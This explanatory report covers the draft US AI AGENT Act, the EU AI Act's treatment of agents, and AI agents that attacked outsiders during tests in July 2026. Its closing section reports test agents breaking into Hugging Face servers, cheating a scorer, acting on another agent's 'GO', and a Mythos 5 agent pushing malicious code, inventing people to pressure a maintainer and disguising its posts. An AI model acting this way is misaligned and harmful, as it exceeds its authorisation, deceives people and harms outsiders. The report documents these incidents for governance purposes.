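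The details below come from the June text, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which may differ in places from the introduced version. AI AGENT stands for Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer.

The draft AI AGENT Act covers "custodial user agents", which are software agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The definition doesn't require a language model or any degree of autonomy, so a simple script that reorders a product could qualify. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services can be platforms, so a popular chatbot might have to admit other companies' agents.

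Whoever operates or offers such an agent must register with the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, before the agent uses a platform's interface. The FTC can allow providers to certify themselves at first, but it or an approved certification body must evaluate each registration within 180 days. It is unclear whether an agent may start work while the evaluation is pending. The FTC can remove a provider from the registry if the provider or its agents break the rules.

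People who run an agent only for themselves count as providers too, so an OpenClaw user who wanted access under the Act would have to register. If 5,000 hobbyists registered, the FTC or the certification bodies would have to finish 5,000 small evaluations in six months. A lighter procedure for people who run one agent for their own use would make sense.

**Authentication.** Platforms must be able to verify that a request is made on a user's behalf, and users need an easy way to withdraw their permission. The draft leaves the method to the FTC, which has 180 days after enactment to write the rules. NIST has the same 180 days to identify or develop standards for delegation credentials, agent identity and records. The token that limited an agent to one flight under £200 would fit this plan well. But because the deadlines are the same, the FTC might have to finish its rules before it knows which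 standards NIST has chosen.

**Equal access.** Warner's draft would require large platforms to provide an interface through which agents can act "on the same terms as a user", and to offer it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A platform that runs a competing agent would have to offer rivals an equivalent connection. Platforms could charge for heavy use in proportion to their costs and risks. China's industry ministry is promoting declarations in which app developers choose whether to admit agents, whereas the draft would take most of that choice away from the largest platforms.

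**Refusal and appeal.** A platform may refuse an agent if:

- its provider has not registered
- it repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity
- the customer has withdrawn consent
- it fails the platform's privacy and security standards

The platform writes those standards, but they must follow industry best practice and go no further than is reasonably necessary to deal with a threat. The platform must also file them with the FTC, which publishes them. If a platform uses the standards to refuse an agent, it must report the refusal to the FTC, give the provider its reasons and allow time to fix the problem. The draft provisionally sets this period at 14 days. The provider can then appeal to the FTC, which can order access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted.

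Fines could be large because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. A platform that wrongly blocked an agent with 100,000 users could face fines for 100,000 violations.

### Comet under the bill

Amazon's store is almost certainly large enough for the bill to cover it. Comet's Assistant is a harder case, because an agent that poses as Chrome is not dealing with Amazon in a "transparent" way. Perplexity would first have to register and identify the Assistant. Amazon could then refuse it for only some of the reasons in its letter.

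| Amazon's complaint about Comet | Would it justify a refusal under the June draft? |
|---|---|
| It does not identify itself | Yes, if Perplexity has not registered. Probably also if Perplexity has registered but breaks a published security standard on identification |
| Attackers can hijack it | Yes, if it fails a reasonable and published security standard |
| It may miss the best price or delivery option | Probably not, although the agent's own duties to its user cover careless shopping |
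| It cannot add items to an existing delivery | No, and Amazon would have to provide a suitable interface |
| Monitoring it costs money | No, but Amazon could charge a reasonable fee for heavy use |

Under the draft AI AGENT Act, to block Perplexity in August 2025, Amazon would have had to point to a published standard, tell the FTC and give Perplexity two weeks to comply. Perplexity could have appealed the block instead of releasing a software update that evaded it.

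Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill provides a separate interface for agents but doesn't address software that controls a browser and acts as the user. Perplexity could register and use the new interface, or keep its current method and rely on the Ninth Circuit. If the browser route remains easier, some operators will avoid the registry and the duties that come with it.

The draft bill doesn't mention the CFAA. It preserves a list of existing laws and "any other privacy or security provision of Federal law". Amazon could argue that this includes the CFAA, and that an agent it has turned away is still unauthorised. A court would more likely treat a right of access granted by Congress as authorisation, but adding one sentence about the CFAA to the bill could settle the matter.

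### An agent paid to favour one airline

Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) says in its summary of the bill that agents will have a "duty of loyalty" to their users. In law, this usually means putting another person's interests ahead of one's own. The June text doesn't use the phrase, but it prohibits an agent from managing a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent at the user's expense, causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

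Suppose a traveller in Boston uses an agent on a large travel site and asks for the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on 12 May. Airline A charges $480, while Airline B charges $520 and pays the agent's operator $25 for each booking. If the agent books Airline B, the traveller pays $40 more so that the operator can earn $25. This would be a clear violation, and the agent would also have ignored the traveller's instruction.

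The operator couldn't avoid the duties by writing "we may prioritise partner airlines" in its terms of service, because users cannot waive the duties by contract or by any form of consent. Conflicting terms also do not lower what a user may reasonably expect. The agent could probably still show both fares, disclose the commission and let the traveller choose. If the traveller then picked Airline B for its better seats, the agent would be following the traveller's direction.

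If both airlines charge $480 and fly at the same time, the traveller loses nothing by flying with Airline B. The commission alone would probably not break the rule, unless the traveller could reasonably expect an agent with no financial interest in the choice.

Most real cases would be harder to judge. If a user asks for "a good flight" and Airline B leaves at ten in the morning rather than five, Airline B may be worth the extra $40. The draft requires agents to keep records of their actions, but a record that the agent booked Airline B doesn't show why. An investigator could run the same requests with and without the commission and compare how often the agent chose Airline B. If that share rose from 30% to 60% when Airline B paid a commission, the commission would be the obvious explanation.

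The draft's wording is also flawed. It prohibits conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", which is software and can't receive money. The FTC would presumably read this phrase to include the operator, but the bill should name the operator explicitly.

The rule could disrupt one plan for making money from agents. PPC Land reports that in late 2024 Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, described a future in which merchants compete for an agent's attention in the background and the user never sees an advertisement. Merchants could still compete by offering the user a lower price, but paying the operator would be risky whenever the payment influenced the agent's choice. The draft also prohibits using customers' data for advertising or profiling. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such duties to push operators towards subscriptions and flat fees.

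A duty of loyalty would not have prevented the wrong ticket in the London example, because the agent that read 12/5 as 5 December gained nothing from the mistake. The relevant rule is a separate duty to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, who might well have asked which date the traveller meant. The draft doesn't determine who would pay for the ticket. It gives users a way to complain to the FTC but no new right to sue.

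An agent's loyalty to its user also doesn't protect outsiders, such as the gym customer who lost a reservation. A platform could refuse an agent that repeatedly caused such harm, but a single incident might not be enough on that ground.

### The case for letting platforms refuse

Amazon's best argument is about security. An agent inside a customer's account can see addresses and past orders and can spend money. The browser company Brave disclosed several prompt injection flaws in Comet in October 2025, and Amazon cites a separate attack in its letter that could make the Assistant steal data with one click. A customer can accept such risks for one account, but if attackers find a way to hijack an agent with 100,000 users, Amazon will face thousands of fraudulent orders at once, and many of those customers will call Amazon rather than Perplexity.

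Platforms are also well placed to notice fraud, because they see patterns across many accounts. But if an agent is disguised, the platform can't tell whether a sudden burst of ten orders in a minute comes from a thief or from the customer's agent. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group that filed a brief supporting Amazon, argued that bots which misidentify themselves to get past access restrictions break the CFAA.

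Amazon also has an interest in controlling its own store, which it built and for which it pays for the servers and handles returns. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Amazon threatens legal action against Perplexity over claims of illegal conduct*, Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, and argued that Comet has the same obligations towards the businesses it deals with. An airline can negotiate with a travel agency over refunds and customer service before letting it sell tickets. Under Warner's bill, a large platform would have to admit any agent that met the conditions, and Davis Wright Tremaine asks to what extent this might give attackers new ways to get in.

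Amazon itself has not always asked for consent. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (January 2026) described a stationery seller, Sarah Burzio, who didn't sell on Amazon but began to receive orders from Amazon email addresses. An experimental Amazon tool had copied her listings and was buying the products for Amazon's customers, some of whom complained. This makes Amazon a poor advocate for requiring consent, but Burzio's experience also shows why a seller might want to be asked first.

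### The case for letting users choose

Amazon's customers already have the right to browse the store, compare prices and buy. Perplexity's supporters see the agent as a tool that lets them do these things with less effort. People with poor eyesight or little time may benefit most. Under the June draft, an agent would get no greater access than its user has, so the Act would not entitle it to Amazon's internal data or another customer's orders.

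Platforms have reasons besides security to keep agents out. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land, and an agent that ignores sponsored products threatens that income. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* argues that agents can help people find the best deals and avoid "dark patterns", designs that trick users into unintended choices. A platform that can veto any agent can exclude the ones that are good at finding deals and avoiding these designs.

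Competition among agents also depends on access. A start-up will struggle to attract users if its agent can't enter the largest shop, however good the agent is.

Supporters of users' choice also object to using an anti-hacking law for this purpose. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. If a platform's refusal were enough to make access a crime, companies could turn their terms of service into criminal law.

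### Identification in return for access

None of these arguments justifies disguising an agent from a shop that is trying to detect fraud. But since the August ruling, an operator whose agent runs on the customer's computer has had little legal incentive to identify it. Warner's bill would offer agents access in return for identification, which seems better for both sides than shops repeatedly blocking agents and operators updating them to get around the blocks.

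Whether the draft Act would work depends largely on the security standards, which platforms write and could make hard for rivals to meet. The FTC can overturn an unjustified refusal, but the June draft sets no deadline for deciding an appeal. The platform can also keep the agent out while the provider fixes the alleged problem. If Amazon refused an agent on 20 November, the 14 days would end on 4 December, after Black Friday. Even if the provider won its appeal in January, it would have missed the busiest shopping weeks of the year. A short deadline for deciding appeals would reduce this risk.

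The bill should also make clear whether a platform can require a human to confirm an agent's non-refundable purchases. The phrase "on the same terms as a user" could rule that out, since a user who clicks "buy" doesn't need anyone else's approval. But the draft lets the FTC set special terms for particular commercial settings, including limits on what an agent may do there, and the FTC could use that power to allow such a requirement.

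## The EU AI Act applied to agents

Warner's bill would create a new set of rules for agents, whereas the European Union already has a binding law that covers them, the AI Act. Few companies sold agents when lawmakers drafted it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It works much like EU law on toys or machinery. A company must make sure that a product meets certain requirements before putting it on the market, and the requirements are strictest for products whose intended use could seriously harm people's safety or rights.

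### A definition broad enough for agents

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The assistant that booked the flight to Lisbon easily meets this definition. It infers from a short request which pages to open and which fare to pick, and its payment changes the airline's records and the traveller's bank balance.

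According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", although agents are not a separate legal category. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks. When it does, one set of rules applies to the model and another to the system around it. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

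The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the fields in which outside testing bodies can specialise, and doesn't define the term. The list places agentic AI among emerging technologies "not covered by other codes", although another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models, which include most agents.

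The Act places most of its duties on three parties. A model provider puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. A system provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. People who use an agent privately, such as a traveller booking a holiday or someone running OpenClaw at home, are not deployers under the Act. The Act has no separate role for the agent operator, the company that runs the harness.

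### A hiring agent and the companies behind it

Suppose a software firm in Lyon builds an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates, invites the best to interviews and drafts rejection emails. The firm buys access to a language model from an AI company and runs it in a harness that a Dutch company hosts. The Lyon firm sells the agent under its own name, and a supermarket chain uses it to hire delivery drivers.

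The agent is high-risk under Article 6(2) because point 4(a) of Annex III lists systems for recruiting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Lyon firm is the system provider, even though it made neither the model nor the harness.

| Duty | Lyon firm (system provider) | Supermarket (deployer) | AI company (model provider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9: find and reduce risks throughout the agent's life, including foreseeable misuse | Article 26(1) and (5): follow the instructions and monitor the agent | Article 55: assess and reduce systemic risks, if the model is in that class |
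| Logging | Articles 12 and 19: build in automatic logs and keep those it controls for at least six months | Article 26(6): keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No duty to log the agent's actions |
| Human oversight | Article 14: design the agent so that people can monitor, override and stop it | Article 26(2): assign competent, trained people | None for the agent |
| Disclosure | Article 13: instruct the supermarket. Article 50(1): make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Article 26(11): tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them | Article 53: document the model for firms that build on it |
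| Incident reports | Article 73: report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days | Article 26(5): tell the Lyon firm immediately, then the authority | Article 55: report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, if the model poses systemic risk |

The Lyon firm assesses its own compliance before selling the agent. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside body to check them.

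Suppose a recruiter at the supermarket notices in May that the agent has been ranking applicants over 50 lower than equally qualified younger ones. The supermarket has to tell the Lyon firm. The firm probably has to report the problem, because a "serious incident" can be a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The firm needs the logs to find the cause, but they are on the Dutch company's servers, and Articles 19 and 26(6) only require the Lyon firm and the supermarket to keep logs they control.

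The Lyon firm therefore has to secure the logs by contract. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended, requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. The July amendments also introduced fines for breaking this rule. It is less clear that an authority could fine the Dutch company, because the fines apply to "providers and operators" and the Act's definition of an operator does not mention companies that only supply a component.

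The agent's design also affects what oversight can achieve. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) suggests pausing only the steps that depend on a human's approval. The hiring agent could then hold each rejection email until a recruiter has looked at the application, while continuing to arrange interviews.

### How a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), another company takes over the provider's duties if it:

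- puts its own name on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The last of these matters most for agents, because a customer can change an agent's purpose without writing any code. Suppose the supermarket subscribes to a general office agent instead of buying the Lyon agent. The general agent's terms exclude recruitment, but a manager types "rank these 80 applications". If that counts as changing the purpose, the supermarket becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must produce the risk assessment, technical documentation and logging that the Lyon firm would have supplied.

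The original provider must normally help in such cases by sharing documentation and known weaknesses and by giving access for testing. But it does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The supermarket could then have all the duties without any right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. That is harsh on a small employer, but making a company support a use it had forbidden would also be unfair. The provider could prevent many such cases by building the agent to refuse to rank applicants.

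A company that adapts the model itself is much less likely to become a model provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission sets the threshold at an adaptation that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the Lyon firm fine-tuned its model on past applications, it would almost certainly use far less.

The Act exempts open-source projects from some obligations. Suppliers of free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, do not need the written agreement, so the OpenClaw Foundation would not owe one to a firm that built a hiring agent on its code. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems from the whole Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the disclosure rules. It is debatable whether OpenClaw is an AI system, because it infers nothing until a user connects a model. If it is one, the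 disclosure rules probably apply, since it exchanges messages with people.

### One agent, many purposes

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses are high-risk. A regulator checks whether a system has such a use by looking at its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines by the provider's instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation.

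This works well for a program that only screens applications, but the maker of a general agent can't predict what each customer will ask it to do. Nannini and colleagues say the maker can either exclude high-risk uses, both in its contracts and in the software, or build the whole product to the strictest standard it can foresee needing.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make the first option more demanding. The Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help if the provider's advertising promoted them.

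Suppose two suppliers sell the supermarket identical office agents. One advertises an agent that "handles any task in your company", while the other excludes recruitment in all its materials, including its advertisements and manual. If the manager asks the first supplier's agent to rank job applications, that supplier is already the provider of a high-risk system and the supermarket is only a deployer. If the manager asks the second supplier's agent to do the same, the supermarket may become the provider, even though the applicants face the same risk.

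The Commission would also close some loopholes. A ranking tool would stay in the high-risk class even if a recruiter makes the final decision. A provider also could not avoid that class by dividing a hiring agent into a sorter, a summariser and a scheduler and calling each one harmless, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system. It explicitly extends this principle to "agentic AI systems" whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose together.

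A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it only:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a human has completed
- detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them
- prepares for a later assessment

These exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, for example by predicting how well they will perform at work.

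An agent can easily move from an exempt task to a high-risk one. The Commission would exempt a tool that writes a job description from a human's list of tasks and qualifications, but a tool that chooses the necessary qualifications itself would be high-risk. The distinction makes sense because unnecessary requirements can exclude good candidates. A manager who asks an agent to "write an advert for a warehouse supervisor" may not realise that leaving out the qualifications makes the task high-risk.

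Another of the Commission's examples is a platform that helps consumers find self-employed people for various tasks, which is high-risk because its ranking affects those people's access to work. If the assistant that booked the flight also recommended private tour guides in Lisbon, ranking the guides could, by analogy, be a high-risk use, but spending the traveller's money on a non-refundable ticket would not be.

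The ticket example shows the larger problem with basing tiers on purpose. If the travel agency offered its assistant in France, the agency or its supplier would have to make sure customers knew they were dealing with AI, and data protection law would also apply. But the Act would not require the assistant to ask before paying, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. For the same reason, it would not require an agent to ask before deleting a user's emails or canceling a stranger's gym reservation.

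Other product law leaves a similar gap. Nannini and colleagues argue that the General Product Safety Regulation probably doesn't cover software on its own, and that the Cyber Resilience Act addresses protection against attacks, not harm from an agent's normal operation. Someone who suffers a loss may still be able to claim compensation, in some cases under the Product Liability Directive.

The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the draft appeared in May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The AI Office is also preparing guidelines on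 responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### The dates after the July amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation (Article 5), and staff training in AI (Article 4) |
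| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers (Articles 53 and 55) |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties (Article 50) and the Commission's enforcement powers over models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The duty to report serious incidents, set out in Article 73, is in a different chapter of the Act, which the amendments did not postpone. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, does not apply yet. The Lyon firm therefore probably does not have to report anything under Article 73 until December 2027.

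Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the disclosure rules in Article 50 have applied since August despite the other delays, and that the Commission has published guidelines on them. If the Lyon agent chats with applicants, they must be told that it is an AI system. Nannini and colleagues argue that transparency should also cover people who receive an agent's emails or whose accounts it changes.

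Article 111(2) also exempts systems already on the market before the new date from the high-risk rules, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside those rules, and the Lyon firm could even sell the unchanged product to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

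This gives companies a reason to release agents just before the deadline and then avoid major changes. The advantage would probably be short-lived for most agents, because companies often replace models and add tools. But a company might put off a safety improvement because it would count as a significant design change. The Commission could reduce this problem by stating in its guidelines that changes which only make a system safer do not end the exemption.

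### What the Commission can do now

The duties of model providers started a year before the Commission could enforce them with fines. The original *Article 113* applied the chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025 but left out Article 101, which provides for fines on model providers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and information from model providers (Article 91)
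- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts (Article 92)
- require a provider to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93)
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101)

A model's suitability for agents affects how closely the Commission supervises it. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have additional duties, including adversarial testing and cybersecurity. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as systemic. The voluntary code of practice for model providers also covers the use of models in agents.

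The July amendments gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, similar authority over some complete systems. Under Article 75, it alone supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can demand access to a system, inspect a company's premises and impose fines. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may show how far these powers extend to agents that are still being tested.

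If the AI company sold its own hiring agent, the AI Office would supervise that agent. National authorities would supervise the Lyon firm's agent, because the firm bought its model from someone else. They would supervise the supermarket in both cases.

### Agents that change after the assessment

The Lyon firm assesses its agent before selling it, but the agent's behaviour may change later. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent can change:

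- **Expected adaptation.** The agent picks from a documented list of tools or uses information from earlier in the same session. If the provider tested and documented this, it is not a substantial modification.
- **Continued learning.** The agent's model trains on new data after release. This may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent finds new ways to combine tools, builds up memories that alter its decisions, or learns to avoid oversight.

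They argue that a provider who can't detect drift can't know whether the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment, and so can't show that it meets the requirements on logging (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14), accuracy and robustness (Article 15) or monitoring after sale (Article 72). They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market, and call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk".

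The timing in Nannini and colleagues' paper is out of date. When it was published in April 2026, the high-risk requirements were due to apply in August. The July amendments allow a company to sell a hiring agent without meeting those requirements until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems might protect it for longer. That exemption might continue even if the agent drifts without being redesigned, because Article 111(2) refers to changes in a system's design.

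The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion covers fewer agents than it seems to. A law that requires providers to trace a system's behaviour excludes systems whose behaviour they cannot trace. Providers have considerable control over how many agents have this problem. The Lyon firm could keep the model on one version, limit the agent to five tools and erase its memory after each vacancy. Nannini and colleagues recommend similar measures, including saved versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and automatic alerts when its behaviour moves too far from the original assessment.

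For example, the Lyon firm could keep 500 old applications and have the agent screen them again every month. If it shortlists 100 at launch and 140 in March, the agent has almost certainly changed, because that difference is about three times the typical random variation. With only 50 applications, an increase from 10 to 14 could easily be chance. The firm would also have to compare groups of applicants, because the agent could keep shortlisting 100 people while replacing many of the women with men.

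Such a test is practical for one agent with a narrow job, but much harder for a group of agents that divide up the work, remember past cases and use other companies' tools. Nannini and colleagues report that no mature methods exist for evaluating drift in such groups. Their conclusion is therefore most convincing for complex systems, and the Act may push companies towards simpler agents in hiring, credit and education. That seems acceptable in fields where a mistake can deny someone a job or a loan.

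Providers might also try to avoid the rule by describing the agent's behaviour very broadly in advance. If the Lyon firm wrote in its documentation that the agent "may use any available tool in any order", it could argue that it had foreseen all later behaviour. But it would then have to show that all of this behaviour was safe. An authority should accept a broad description only if the provider's tests covered the same range of behaviour.

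### Who would monitor the agents

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more broadly that the Act depends on three assumptions that are weaker for agents: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clearly defined role.

They illustrate this with Anthropic's experiments in which Claude ran an office vending machine. The agent found products that staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Checking single answers for accuracy would probably have missed these failures, because much of the loss came from a series of decisions and from people exploiting the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most relevant here of the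 qualities that the Act requires, but they add that it is difficult to achieve.

**Monitoring and enforcement.** Gardhouse and colleagues warn that dividing work between national authorities and the AI Office could delay action. The amendments help where one company makes both the model and the agent, but not in the Lyon example. If the cause of the age bias were in the model, the national authority responsible for the agent would need the AI Office, which supervises the model. Even where the AI Office is in charge of the whole system, it has up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request, during which an agent that screened 200 applications a day would process about 24,000.

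**Self-regulation.** The Act gives providers a lot of discretion, and industry helps write the standards they follow. Gardhouse and colleagues fear that this could weaken the limits on agents. The Lyon firm decides whether its product is high-risk, whether an exception applies and whether it complies. The usual defence is that the provider knows the product best and that an authority can later check its documents and fine it. This is reasonable for a stable product, but an agent may have changed by the time an inspector reads the file. Requiring the provider to keep the results of regular tests, like the monthly one above, would give inspectors more useful evidence.

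Supervising agents takes expensive technical expertise, which Gardhouse and colleagues say governments struggle to provide. Under the amended Article 64, the AI Office must receive "adequate resources", but the amount is left to the normal budget process. The AI Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules, but this will not pay for the engineers it needs to discover the breaches.

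Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that disclosure between companies does not solve the problem of divided responsibility. The amended Article 25 specifies what the original provider must share and adds fines, which should help the Lyon firm negotiate with a large model company. But a document about the model's general weaknesses may not explain why this agent, in this harness, ranked older drivers lower.

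### Whether the general terms are enough

The best argument for the Act's general terms is that a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether an agent, a simpler program or a fixed formula ranked the applications. A special law for agents would need a definition, and companies could redesign their products to fall outside it. China's policy lists five abilities but doesn't specify how much of each a system needs. Under the EU Act, nobody has to decide whether the Lyon product is an agent, because its use in hiring is enough for the rules to apply.

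The Act's general terms can also cover new kinds of systems. Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's autonomy and risks, so an agent that sends emails by itself needs stronger controls than one that only drafts them. The Commission's draft guidelines address linked agents without any change to the law. If Parliament had written detailed rules in 2021, they would probably have covered chatbots and would now be out of date.

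This argument is convincing for agents with a listed purpose. For the hiring agent, better guidelines, standards and inspectors would probably help more than a new category of "agent" in the Act. The argument is much less convincing for the agent that buys a ticket or deletes an inbox, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, however it is interpreted.

The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III without new legislation, but Article 7(1) allows this only within the eight existing areas, which include employment and education. Travel and ordinary shopping are outside those areas, so requiring agents to ask before making a non-refundable purchase would need new legislation.

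## Agents that attacked outsiders during tests in July 2026

The EU Act regulates products such as the hiring agent in Lyon and the booking assistant mainly once somebody sells or uses them. In July 2026, agents that were still being tested attacked people and companies that had no part in the tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Later that month, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body.

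Both tests measured how well models can attack computer systems. The testers had turned off or reduced the filters that normally stop customers from using the models for hacking, in order to see the models' full ability.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that some tasks may have no solution. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, carried out the rest.

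OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal software service. About 700 went on to join the attack. Unsolved tasks seem to have prompted much of this activity, since they made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

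Most of the agents had already worked out the right flag by cheating. They inferred from a public paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flag, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used login details that people had accidentally exposed online, including those for four accounts on four other services. Some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and left. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to touch Hugging Face, but went ahead when another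 agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after an outage on 4 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were sending messages again a day later.

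Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after an alarm about suspicious activity in its systems, and announced this the next day.

### The British test

AISI gave seven models a simulated network to break into and ran the exercise 122 times. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people or organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

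In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their own coding agents, to run the code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

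Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). This figure does not reliably indicate the model's usual rate of misconduct, because the filters were off and the runs affected one another. One agent left account details and instructions that later agents found and used.

It is also unclear how far the agent believed its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that GitHub was "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave bad reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations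 where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. AISI (2026) reported in October that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

### Who controlled what

| Role | Hugging Face break-in | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | OpenAI | Anthropic for 17 actions, OpenAI for two |
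| Agent operator, running the harness | OpenAI | AISI |
| Who set the permissions | OpenAI, which allowed no direct internet access | AISI, which allowed open internet access |
| Outsiders at risk | Hugging Face, its users and account holders on other services | The project's maintainers, other GitHub users and GitHub |

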